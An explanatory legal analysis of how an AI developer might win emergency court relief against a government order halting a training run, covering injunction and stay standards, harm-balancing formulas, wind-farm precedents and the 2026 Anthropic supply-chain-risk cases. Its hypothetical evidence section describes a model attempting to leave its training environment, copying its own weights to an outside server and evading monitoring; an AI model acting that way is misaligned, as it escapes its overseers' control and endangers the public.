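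The government's position is probably strongest when it asks the appeals court to restore the halt. It would argue that a few more idle days would cost the developer money, whereas training a dangerous model can't be undone. A judge who has had the papers for two hours might agree, even if the government's legal argument looks weak. The developer's best answer would be that the training run has weeks left, so nothing irreversible will happen while the court reads the papers. That answer is less convincing if the government fears the training itself.

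Courts often say that a stay should preserve the status quo, but Barrett pointed out that they have no settled way of defining it. In the Texas case, it could have meant the situation the day before the state passed its law, the day before the lawsuit, or the day the state appealed. Each side in a halt case could use the same uncertainty to argue that ruling in its favor would preserve the status quo.

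The Texas case also shows how quickly orders can reverse each other. On February 29, 2024, a district judge blocked a Texas immigration law. On March 2 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court covering Texas, issued an administrative stay that would let the state enforce the law, but delayed it for a week so the other side could go to the Supreme Court. On March 4 Justice Alito (2024) put the Fifth Circuit's order on hold, the same day the federal government asked him to. On March 19 the Supreme Court let the law take effect. According to Vladeck's *Bonus 72*, the Fifth Circuit then dropped its own administrative stay, so the law was blocked again by 10:44 that night. A developer facing these reversals would have restarted and stopped its run within hours, or more likely would have kept it stopped until the orders stopped changing.

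Administrative stays are supposed to be brief, but no rule sets a maximum length. Barrett warned that a court might use one to avoid the *Nken* factors for too long. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, listed five earlier administrative stays in the Fifth Circuit that lasted between 41 and 85 days. Even the shortest would be longer than the 40 days the developer needs. Where the developer sues could therefore matter a great deal, and a company with a choice of courts should check how the appeals court above each one handles these stays.

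### The Supreme Court's emergency docket

The side that loses in the appeals court can ask the Supreme Court to intervene. The application goes to the justice responsible for that region, who usually asks for a response within about a week and refers important cases to the full Court. The justices can act without oral argument and sometimes give little or no explanation. Granting a stay takes five votes.

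The Court's timing varies widely. In the April 2025 case, about teacher-training grants, it suspended the TRO nine days after the government applied. Later that year it took 67 days to refuse the government's request to deploy the National Guard in Illinois, and the lower court's order stayed in force throughout. A wait that long would suit a developer whose run was still going, since the model would be finished before the justices decided, but it would be disastrous for a developer whose run was stopped.

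The Supreme Court granted most of the Trump administration's emergency requests in 2025. Many of those cases concerned federal spending, staff or immigration, so they offer little guidance on orders that stop a private company's work. But in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Court told lower courts that its emergency rulings should inform how they handle similar cases. One emergency decision on an AI halt order could therefore influence later requests to suspend such orders, even if the justices barely explained it.

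### Whom an injunction protects

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone in the country. An injunction should go no further than necessary to give complete relief to the people who sued.

*CASA* hardly affects an order to one developer, because complete relief for that developer means blocking the whole order. It matters more for an industry-wide cap on training, where competitors may still have to stop after one developer wins an injunction. Those competitors could file their own suits or join a class action, which *CASA* left available. They could also seek a stay of the rule under section 705, because the Court said it was not deciding whether the APA lets judges set aside a rule for everyone. The government argues that *CASA*'s reasoning should limit those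 stays too. A developer that needs relief quickly is therefore safer filing its own suit than relying on another company's victory.

Rule 65, as reproduced by EDRM, also says that an injunction binds only the parties, their officers and employees, and others who act together with them, once they have notice of it. If the developer sued only Commerce officials, another department acting independently might be able to issue its own halt order. The developer's lawyers should therefore name as defendants all the officials who had a part in the first order.

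### A second order with better reasons

An agency that loses because it explained itself badly can issue a new order. The Supreme Court described two options in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a case about the department's attempt to end a program protecting immigrants who came to the United States as children. The agency can explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or it can make a new decision on new grounds if it meets the procedural requirements for one. Those requirements are very light for an order to a single company.

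BOEM took the second route with Revolution Wind. In the first case, its security argument centered on electromagnetic emissions from the project's cable. Three months after losing, it issued the December order with classified evidence, a clearer legal basis and a new concern about radar. That order lasted 21 days, compared with 31 for the first. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the judges blocked only the orders in front of them and were unwilling to supervise what BOEM might do next.

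The government has since tried a third route, through an environmental group's lawsuit against the project's 2023 approval. On October 9, 2026, with all the turbines installed, it asked the court to send the approval back to the Interior Department for reconsideration, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. The two injunctions had let the company finish building, but they couldn't guarantee that it would be allowed to keep operating. An AI developer that completed a training run under an injunction could face the same problem when it wanted to release the model.

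An AI agency could act much faster than BOEM did. If a judge blocked the Friday order because it gave no reasons, officials could serve a new one with reasons the same week, perhaps using information the developer had disclosed in its court filings. The developer would have to update its complaint and ask for relief again. The judge would already know the case and might rule within days, but the new order would be stronger than the first.

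### Three calendars for the Friday order

The calendars below are estimates based on the cases above. They start at 5 p.m. on Friday (day 0), with 40 days of training left. Each assumes that a judge sides with the developer at least once and that training resumes as soon as a court allows it, which leaves out the time engineers would need to restart the run.

| | Best case | Typical case | Worst case |
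|---|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| TRO | Granted on day 3 | Refused on day 5 | Refused on day 5 |
| Preliminary injunction | Day 17 | Day 19 | Day 27 |
| Response on appeal | No stay | Administrative stay from day 20 to day 27, then no further stay | Administrative stay from day 28 to day 69, then a stay for the rest of the appeal |
| Training finishes | Day 43 | Day 66 | No date in sight |

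In the best case, the developer sues on Sunday and a judge grants the TRO on Monday evening after hearing from both sides. The judge replaces it with a preliminary injunction on day 17, just before the TRO expires, so the developer loses three days to the halt. No company in the wind cases did this well, and the only one known to have asked for a TRO didn't get it. To get this result, the developer would probably need the halt order to have an obvious defect, such as citing no statute.

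The typical case assumes about 16 days from lawsuit to ruling, the median in the wind cases. It adds a week for an administrative stay because a government worried about a model would probably appeal, though the wind companies never faced such a stay. The developer gets its model but loses 26 days, so a competitor that was a month behind has nearly caught up.

The worst case combines Dominion's 24-day wait for an injunction with the shortest of the five administrative stays on Sotomayor's list. By day 69 the developer has won in the trial court and completed one more day of training. An appeal could then take many months, after which the developer might prefer to start a newer model from scratch. Some developers would lose before the first judge and not restart training at all.

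## What must a developer prove to win emergency relief?

To get a halt order suspended, a developer has to show that it will probably win the case and that, in the meantime, it would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair. It must also persuade the judge that letting the run continue wouldn't be worse for everyone else. That may be the hardest part, because a judge who thinks the order is probably illegal can still leave it in force if the government makes a believable case that the model is dangerous.

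### The tests for injunctions and stays

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) sets the test for a preliminary injunction. The developer must establish four things:

- It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning its legal claims.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.
- The balance of equities, which compares the harm to each side, tips in its favor.
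- An injunction is in the public interest.

For a stay, courts use four similar factors from the deportation case *Nken v. Holder*. The same factors apply when the government asks an appeals court to restore a halt. The *Nken* opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a "strong showing" of likely success and treats that and irreparable harm as the most important factors. In a 2024 opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court follows the same principles as every other federal court.

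In a dispute between two companies, courts weigh harm to the defendant and the public interest separately. Under *Nken*, courts combine the two when the government is the opposing party, because the government is supposed to represent the public. An agency defending a halt order has no profits to lose, so it would argue almost entirely about the danger to other people.

### Can a strong legal case make up for weaker harm?

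Before *Winter*, some courts used a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one factor could make up for a weaker one on another. The appeals court in *Winter* had required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, a standard the Supreme Court rejected as too lenient. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the Court had never rejected the sliding scale itself, and that she didn't believe it was doing so in *Winter*.

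Appeals courts have disagreed about this ever since. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, requires plaintiffs to prove each factor separately. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepts "serious questions" about an order's legality in place of a likely win, if the plaintiff shows that the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and meets the other two requirements. The D.C. Circuit has leaned toward the stricter view but has not settled the question.

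A San Francisco developer with a respectable but uncertain argument would therefore have a reason to sue at home. The looser test would help it only if the agency's evidence of danger were weak, since the balance of hardships is unlikely to tip sharply toward a company whose model has just broken into a hospital's computers.

### When lost money counts

Losing money usually isn't irreparable harm, because a court can order the losing side to pay it back. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule strictly in 1985 in *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, reproduced by Justia. FERC had cancelled contract terms that required pipelines' customers to take or pay for a minimum amount of gas. Three pipeline companies asked for a stay, predicting that customers would buy less and that the companies might then owe their own suppliers for gas they couldn't sell. They also predicted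 that suppliers would stop dealing with them, but had no evidence that any supplier planned to.

The court called the requests an abuse of the judicial process and published its opinion as guidance for other lawyers. It said irreparable harm must be "both certain and great", imminent, and a direct result of the challenged action. The company must prove that harm with more than "bare allegations". A financial loss that the company could later recover counts only if it threatens the existence of the business.

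Under that rule, a small company with one model and three months of cash might have a better claim than a leading developer that could lose far more money and still survive.

However, the rule about survival applies to *recoverable* losses, and losses caused by the federal government often aren't recoverable. The government is immune from suits for money unless it has agreed to them, and the APA allows only suits for relief "other than money damages". A developer that proved its halt order unlawful would normally get the order lifted but no payment for the lost weeks. A takings claim might produce some compensation but would probably fail.

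The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) both treated an AI company's unrecoverable losses as irreparable, although only the California court granted relief. Some trial judges in Washington, D.C., also want the loss to be serious for the company, since otherwise almost any cost of obeying a federal agency would qualify. A developer should therefore try to prove both that it can't recover its losses and that they are serious.

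A company can also suffer irreparable harm by missing a fixed date. The D.C. Circuit's *In re NTE Connecticut, LLC* (2022) concerned a planned gas-fired power plant. On January 3, 2022, FERC cancelled the company's right to sell generating capacity, which also shut it out of an auction on February 7. FERC refused to suspend its decision, reasoning that economic loss isn't irreparable. The court suspended the decision on February 4 because the company would otherwise have lost a right worth millions of dollars that it couldn't get back.

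The court also thought FERC had very likely broken the law by giving hardly any reasons. FERC had said much of the information was confidential, but the court answered that the APA has no "confidentiality loophole". An agency regulating AI would still have to explain its reasoning if its evidence were secret, perhaps in a redacted document.

### What a paused run loses

The agency will point out that a halted run can resume from a checkpoint. It can cite *Nken*, where the Supreme Court held that deportation isn't automatically irreparable, because people who win their cases can return and get their immigration status back. The agency would argue that pausing a computation isn't automatically irreparable either.

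The developer would do better to concede that the partly trained model is intact on disk and focus on the lost time than to claim that the halt destroys its work.

The cost of idle hardware is the easiest loss to prove. A developer that leased 100,000 chips at a hypothetical $4 an hour each would pay $9.6 million a day whether or not it used them. But a judge would ask what else the chips could do, such as answering customers' queries or running smaller experiments. In *Wisconsin Gas*, the court criticized the pipelines for not saying whether they had tried to find other buyers for their gas. A developer should likewise show that it tried to find other work for its chips, and include in its losses only the cost of those still idle.

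Staff costs are a weaker argument, because most engineers can work on something else for a few weeks. The developer would need evidence that people were leaving, or that it was paying contractors who had nothing to do.

Lost competitive position is probably the developer's largest harm and the hardest to prove. If a competitor releases its model first and signs customers to two-year contracts, the developer can't undo that by winning its case the following spring. But this argument depends on the order stopping only one company. Under an industry-wide cap, American competitors would have to stop too, so the developer could claim only that it was losing customers to foreign ones. The developer could much more easily attack a cap as beyond the agency's authority, but would have more trouble proving that the cap caused it irreparable harm.

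Courts also often treat an ongoing violation of constitutional rights, such as free speech, as irreparable in itself.

A useful sworn statement from the developer's head of infrastructure might read like this, with all the facts invented:

> We lease 100,000 chips for this run at $9.6 million a day. We moved a third of them to other work within two days of the order. We have found no use for the rest, which cost us $6.4 million a day. Our lease ends on March 1, and the owner has promised the chips to another company. If we can't restart by January 20, we can't finish before the lease ends. Two customers have written that they will cancel if we don't deliver by March 15. Their letters are attached.

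The statement gives the judge a date by which to rule, as Revolution Wind did by citing its daily costs and its ship's departure. In it, the company also admits that it has reduced its losses, which makes the remaining figure more believable. The developer should file it quickly, because waiting weeks to sue suggests that the harm isn't urgent. xAI's late filing raised this problem in a case covered in the next section.

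### A formula for comparing the harms

The Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986) offers an unusually explicit way to think about the balance. A manufacturer of surgical staplers tried to drop its American distributor, which held between $10 million and $30 million of unsold stock. The distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and couldn't have paid damages. A developer that can't recover damages from the federal government is in much the same position, even though the government is solvent.

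Judge Posner, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a judge acting in a hurry should choose the option with the lower expected cost of being wrong. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Posner said that harm to third parties could be added to either side, so a danger to the public from an AI model would be part of Hd.

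Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of winning, and refusing the injunction would leave its run idle for 30 days at a hypothetical $10 million a day. Hp is then $300 million, and the left side of the formula is 0.6 × $300 million, or $180 million. The right side, 0.4 × Hd, equals $180 million when Hd is $450 million. The judge should refuse the injunction if the expected harm to the public exceeds $450 million.

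If the only serious danger is a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $450 million corresponds to a 0.045% chance of disaster, or about 1 in 2,200. This is the extra risk from letting the run continue during the lawsuit, and it is much smaller than the chance that AI will ever cause such a disaster.

But the formula is flawed when applied to a halt order, because it multiplies Hd by (1 − P) and the danger from a training run doesn't depend on who is legally right. If the model shuts down a power grid, the blackout is just as bad when the agency cited the wrong statute. The multiplication makes sense in a contract dispute. If the distributor was right, the manufacturer had to honor the contract anyway, so the court didn't wrong it by ordering it to.

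Without the (1 − P) weight, the judge compares $180 million with the whole of Hd. The break-even probability of a $1 trillion disaster falls to 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. The gap between the two versions grows quickly as the developer's case gets stronger:

| Developer's chance of winning | Break-even Hd with the (1 − P) weight | Chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Break-even Hd without it | Chance of a $1 trillion disaster |
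|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $450 million | 0.045% | $180 million | 0.018% |
| 90% | $2.7 billion | 0.27% | $270 million | 0.027% |
| 99% | $29.7 billion | 2.97% | $297 million | 0.030% |

Few judges would be comfortable with the original formula's result in the bottom row, which is to let the run continue despite an almost 3% chance of disaster, simply because the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

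The developer can reply that if the order is unlawful, it will eventually win and finish the run anyway, so an injunction only brings the danger forward. That would justify keeping the (1 − P) weight if nothing could reduce the danger in the meantime. But Congress might pass a law, the agency might issue a valid order, or engineers might fix the problem. If the delay would remove half the danger even when the order was unlawful, the break-even Hd with P at 60% would be about $257 million, or a probability of 0.026%.

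The difference between these thresholds probably matters less than how low they are. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.018% chance of disaster from a 0.045% chance, or perhaps from zero. If judges took the arithmetic literally, an agency could win almost any case by describing a large enough disaster, almost regardless of the developer's losses. A court therefore needs a way to decide when a predicted disaster is credible enough to count.

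Most courts don't apply a formula like this. Posner himself said he wasn't offering a new legal standard and that the factors usually can't be quantified, and he assigned them no numbers in the case. Judge Swygert complained in dissent that "we are never told how to measure" any of the three variables. He thought the traditional test worked because it left room for a judge's discretion.

### What the Navy had to show in *Winter*

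*Winter* shows how far the Supreme Court will trust officials' predictions about security. The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, using sonar to find submarines. In its own assessment, the Navy predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 disturbances of their behavior. But it decided it didn't need to prepare a full environmental impact statement, and environmental groups sued.

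A district judge toured a Navy ship and then let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy objected to two of them. One required it to turn off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards the Navy had accepted. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75% in certain water conditions. The appeals court upheld both restrictions and called the Navy's fears speculative because the Navy had never trained under them.

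The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It said that predictions about an injunction's effects are almost always speculative in that sense, and that the lower courts should have deferred to senior officers' "specific, predictive judgments". The officers had explained in sworn statements why each restriction would spoil the training. For example, an exercise could take days to reach the crucial attack, and a few minutes without sonar could ruin the results. The Court also said that the Navy didn't have to wait until it couldn't train enough sailors before asking for relief, because "by then it may be too late".

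A developer therefore has to prove that its own harm is likely, whereas officials may be able to rely on an informed prediction. A law review article also titled *Winter v. National Resources Defense Council* criticizes the Court's balancing, arguing that it rested on complete deference to the Navy's view of the facts.

The justices also never decided whether the Navy had broken the law. They reasoned that even if it had, the plaintiffs were entitled only to an environmental study, which didn't require stopping the sonar. An AI agency could use this reasoning against a developer with a purely procedural complaint. It would argue that if its only mistake was to give too few reasons, the training run can stay halted until it writes better ones. A developer that claims the agency has no power over training can answer that no amount of explanation would make the order lawful.

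A developer could point to limits in *Winter*. The Court wrote that military interests don't always trump other considerations. It was also deferring to naval officers about training, on which they had decades of experience. A Commerce official predicting what a new kind of model will do has much less experience to draw on. And the Navy wanted to continue its own activity, while an AI agency would be stopping someone else's.

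The majority in *Winter* thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury, so this wasn't "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The agency could argue that a frontier training run looks much more like a new activity. The developer could reply that companies have trained many large models without a disaster, and the agency would say that the new model is more capable than any of them. Ginsburg raised a similar objection in *Winter*, that the Navy was planning more intensive exercises than before.

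### Disasters that have not happened

Courts have little experience of weighing unlikely catastrophes, and the few relevant cases point in different directions.

In 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge was reluctant to restrain the press, but he granted a preliminary injunction because he reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. His reasoning was roughly Posner's formula without the algebra, and the size of the possible disaster decided the result. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

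A lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had the opposite result. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the project, claiming that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case. Despite the scale of the alleged harm, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the plaintiff who appealed had offered only a speculative fear and hadn't shown a credible threat.

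The government made the claim of catastrophe in one case and private citizens made it in the other, which probably explains some of the difference. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress had put that agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in charge of nuclear safety. An agency that Congress has never put in charge of AI training could expect less deference, though a judge would still be reluctant to ignore its scientists.

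### The evidence each side would file

For the developer stopped on day 60, the dispute would probably turn on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Both sides could test the latest checkpoint, if the agency could get access to it. They would answer the same questions differently:

| Question | The agency's evidence | The developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Tests in which the checkpoint broke into a practice network | The same tests run on models already on sale |
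| What does it do unprompted? | Logs of attempts to leave the training environment | Logs showing that staff detected and stopped each attempt |
| What will change in the next 40 days? | A forecast based on earlier checkpoints and smaller models | Past forecasts that turned out to be wrong |
| Could someone steal or misuse it? | An audit of the developer's security | An independent audit, and proof that the company fixed any flaws |
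| Would a smaller step work? | Reasons why monitoring would fail | A written offer to accept monitoring and a ban on release |

Test results favor the agency in that they can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, since a model that fails a test may have needed better instructions or tools. The developer therefore can't prove that its model is harmless and shouldn't promise to. It should instead try to show that the agency's evidence doesn't support a halt, for example because customers can already buy models that pass the same test. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 in June, but no judge ruled on it.

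The agency's statements should be as specific as the Navy's. A statement that "advanced models may pose catastrophic risks" gives a judge nothing to defer to. A judge would give much more weight to one saying that on day 58 the model copied its own weights to an outside server, that the company took 11 hours to notice, and that the agency's engineers expect the model to evade the same monitoring more often as training continues. The agency should also explain why the danger would arise before the case ends.

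The developer has to answer the government's sworn statement point by point. In *Winter*, Justice Breyer agreed that the two contested restrictions on the Navy's sonar training should be lifted, largely because the district judge hadn't explained why she rejected the Navy's detailed sworn statements. A judge inclined to suspend a halt order would need evidence to justify rejecting the government's account, or an appeals court might reverse the ruling. Engineers who can explain exactly what happened, using the logs, would be more useful than a well-known professor who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated.

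The developer's best evidence may be its offer to accept conditions. Besides disconnecting the run from the internet, it could let government testers examine every new checkpoint and agree to stop if the model crosses a stated threshold. Those conditions reduce Hd in the formula without adding much to the developer's costs. The agency could still argue that nobody can reliably contain a model like this one, but it would need evidence specific to this model and these conditions.

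## How have courts ruled on emergency requests involving AI developers?

Judges ruled on at least four emergency requests from AI developers in 2026, and the developers won only one. Anthropic persuaded a federal judge in California to block the government's attempt to shut it out of federal business, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a closely related decision. xAI, which makes the Grok models, failed to block two state laws. None of these cases concerned an order to stop training. Florida's request for a ban on new OpenAI models comes closer, but there the state is asking for emergency relief, not the developer.

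### The dispute over Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

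On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats were contradictory, since a company can't be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was being designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with it. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters making the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713.

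These measures restricted who could buy from Anthropic or work with it, but did not stop it from training or releasing models. The cases are still useful precedents for a halt order because Anthropic asked for urgent relief and the government cited national security in response.

Anthropic had to sue in two places. It could challenge the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation in an ordinary district court. But section 4713 belongs to a 2018 procurement law under which a company petitions the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explained. These dates come from case records for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit:

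| Step in 2026 | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sues | March 9 | March 9 |
| It asks for emergency relief | March 9 | March 11 |
| Ruling on that request | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Ruling on the merits | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25 |

### An injunction in 17 days

Anthropic asked the California court for a temporary restraining order. At a 21-minute video conference on March 10, Judge Rita Lin decided to treat the request as a motion for a preliminary injunction, so that the government could respond and both sides could submit more evidence. The government filed its opposition on March 17, along with a memo Anthropic had never seen, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael explained the designation. Anthropic answered with two sworn statements on March 20, and Lin heard argument on March 24.

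She granted the injunction two days later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, close to the median in the wind farm cases. Lin then delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could ask an appeals court for a stay, and Anthropic didn't object. On that schedule, a developer that had stopped training on February 27 would have lost 34 days of training.

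### Punishment for public criticism

Lin thought Anthropic would probably prove that officials had retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

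Much of the evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was being hostile in the press.

The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of anything Anthropic said. This was its best argument, since Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to those terms. Lin answered that the department had accepted the same restrictions for about a year, during which Anthropic passed an 18-month security review. If the terms had been the problem, the department could have stopped using Claude. It had no obvious reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in a customer service chatbot or the National Endowment for the Arts from using it to design a website.

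This ruling may help other developers less than it appears to. Lin distinguished an earlier case about federal unions, in which the president's order had a legitimate security basis and the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued with it. A halt order that described a break-in and left out the chief executive's opinions would look much more like the union order. A developer's retaliation claim would be strong mainly if officials were as outspoken about it as they were about Anthropic.

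### No emergency, and no hearing

Lin also found that the government had probably violated due process. She reasoned that Anthropic had a protected interest because the measures barred it from government work and damaged its reputation. She didn't decide whether Anthropic had also lost property. A developer with a halted run would need to address that question, since it might keep all its government contracts while its chips sat idle.

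The government said the matter had been too urgent to hear Anthropic before acting. Lin found no evidence of urgency. The department had worked with Anthropic under the disputed terms for over a year, and it planned to take six months to remove Claude from its systems. She accepted that real urgency can justify a later hearing, for example when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. If an agency gave a developer two weeks to wind down a training run, the developer could likewise object that there was time for a hearing first.

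She also thought a hearing could have prevented mistakes. Michael's memo suggested that Anthropic might change or disable Claude after the military had installed it. Anthropic's head of public sector work swore that the company had no access to models running on the military's isolated systems. Michael didn't dispute this in his reply, and the government's lawyer knew of no evidence against it.

### The wrong statute and missing steps

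Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit that reading, because it had openly told the department what it wouldn't allow.

The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to decide that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell congressional committees which ones he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had led much of the negotiation with Anthropic, wrote it.

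On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Michael's memo calling the company an unacceptable national security threat.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which Hegseth had announced on social media, had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he didn't know. The government still wouldn't agree to an injunction against the ban. Lin held that the post was probably final agency action because Hegseth had called it immediate and final. Law firms had already told contractors to review their use of Claude. A developer could therefore argue that an official who posts "stop training now,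 this is final" has issued an order that a court can review, even if no letter follows.

### The harm and the injunction's reach

Anthropic had unusually specific evidence of harm. Three deals worth over $180 million had collapsed just before closing, and more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns. Its chief financial officer expected the company to lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic could never recover this money as damages. Lin also treated the constitutional violations as irreparable harm in themselves.

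The government named one specific danger, that an untrustworthy company might sabotage a model used in national security systems. Judge Lin gave this no weight because her injunction didn't require anyone to use Claude. That reasoning would not apply to a halt order, because if a judge suspends an order to stop training, the activity that officials fear starts again.

The injunction covered 17 agencies. Lin left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had acted on the president's order. She set the bond at $100.

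### The final judgment in August

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. Lin held a hearing on July 27 and ruled for Anthropic a month later in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, accepting that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the military had installed it and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

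The remaining claim was that the department couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had based this distrust mainly on the company's criticism of them. She also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in several sensitive areas, which it would be unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage.

Anthropic won its retaliation, due process and APA claims, except against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. It lost its ultra vires claim but won a separate claim under section 558 of the APA, which bars agencies from imposing sanctions that no law authorizes. According to the case summary for the Northern District of California, Lin set aside the agencies' actions carrying out the president's order, along with the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors. A developer halted on a president's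 instructions could bring the same kind of claim against the agencies that carry them out.

Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, and this time she refused to delay her order by seven days. The final judgment came 171 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast for a case of this size, but it is more than four times the 40 days of training left in the Friday example.

### Why the D.C. Circuit refused a stay

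Like the emergency powers over aircraft and mines, Section 4713 lets officials act before they hear from the company. Normally an agency must notify the company and give it 30 days to respond. If the agency's head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the company immediately and complete those steps as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this faster procedure. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received notice on March 4 but not the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued. A developer served with a halt order might likewise have to write its first court papers before seeing the agency's reasons.

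On April 8, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm but described the harm as mainly financial. They saw no sign that the company had stopped speaking out during the case, and they thought a hearing would be valuable to it only as a way to keep its contracts.

The government's lawyers also used Amodei's statements against Anthropic. He had publicly reassured customers that the designation wouldn't affect the "vast majority" of them, and had written to staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app ranked second in the app store. A chief executive has good reasons to calm customers and employees after a government order, but the government can use those statements in court.

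The judges weighed these losses against the military's need to choose its own suppliers during an active conflict. They described the losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Because they found that the military's need outweighed that risk, they didn't consider whether Hegseth had broken the law. The Supreme Court had likewise declined to consider whether the Navy had broken the law in the Navy sonar case.

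The weakest part of this reasoning is the claim that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with Anthropic, because the department could have stopped buying Claude without designating the company. A stay would mainly have let the department's contractors keep using Claude in military work. That would have been a real imposition, but a smaller one than making the department itself use Claude.

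An agency defending a halt order would quote the D.C. Circuit's line about a single private company. The developer could answer that the court was protecting the military's control over its own purchases in wartime, whereas a halt order controls what a private company does with its own computers. This answer would be strongest if the agency had little evidence of danger. If the model had already attacked a hospital, the public's interest in halting it would be at least as strong as the military interest that led the court to rule against Anthropic.

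The government also suggested that 41 U.S.C. 1327, the provision on court review, did not give the D.C. Circuit power to grant a stay. The judges didn't need to decide this. If a future law used similar terms to send challenges to halt orders to one appeals court, a developer could spend its first week arguing about whether the court could grant early relief.

### An expedited case that took 200 days

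The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on May 19. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed receptive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

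Two days later the court asked for more briefs. In June it combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic and ordered another round of briefs, over the objection of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. The court ruled on September 25, which was 200 days after Anthropic first petitioned.

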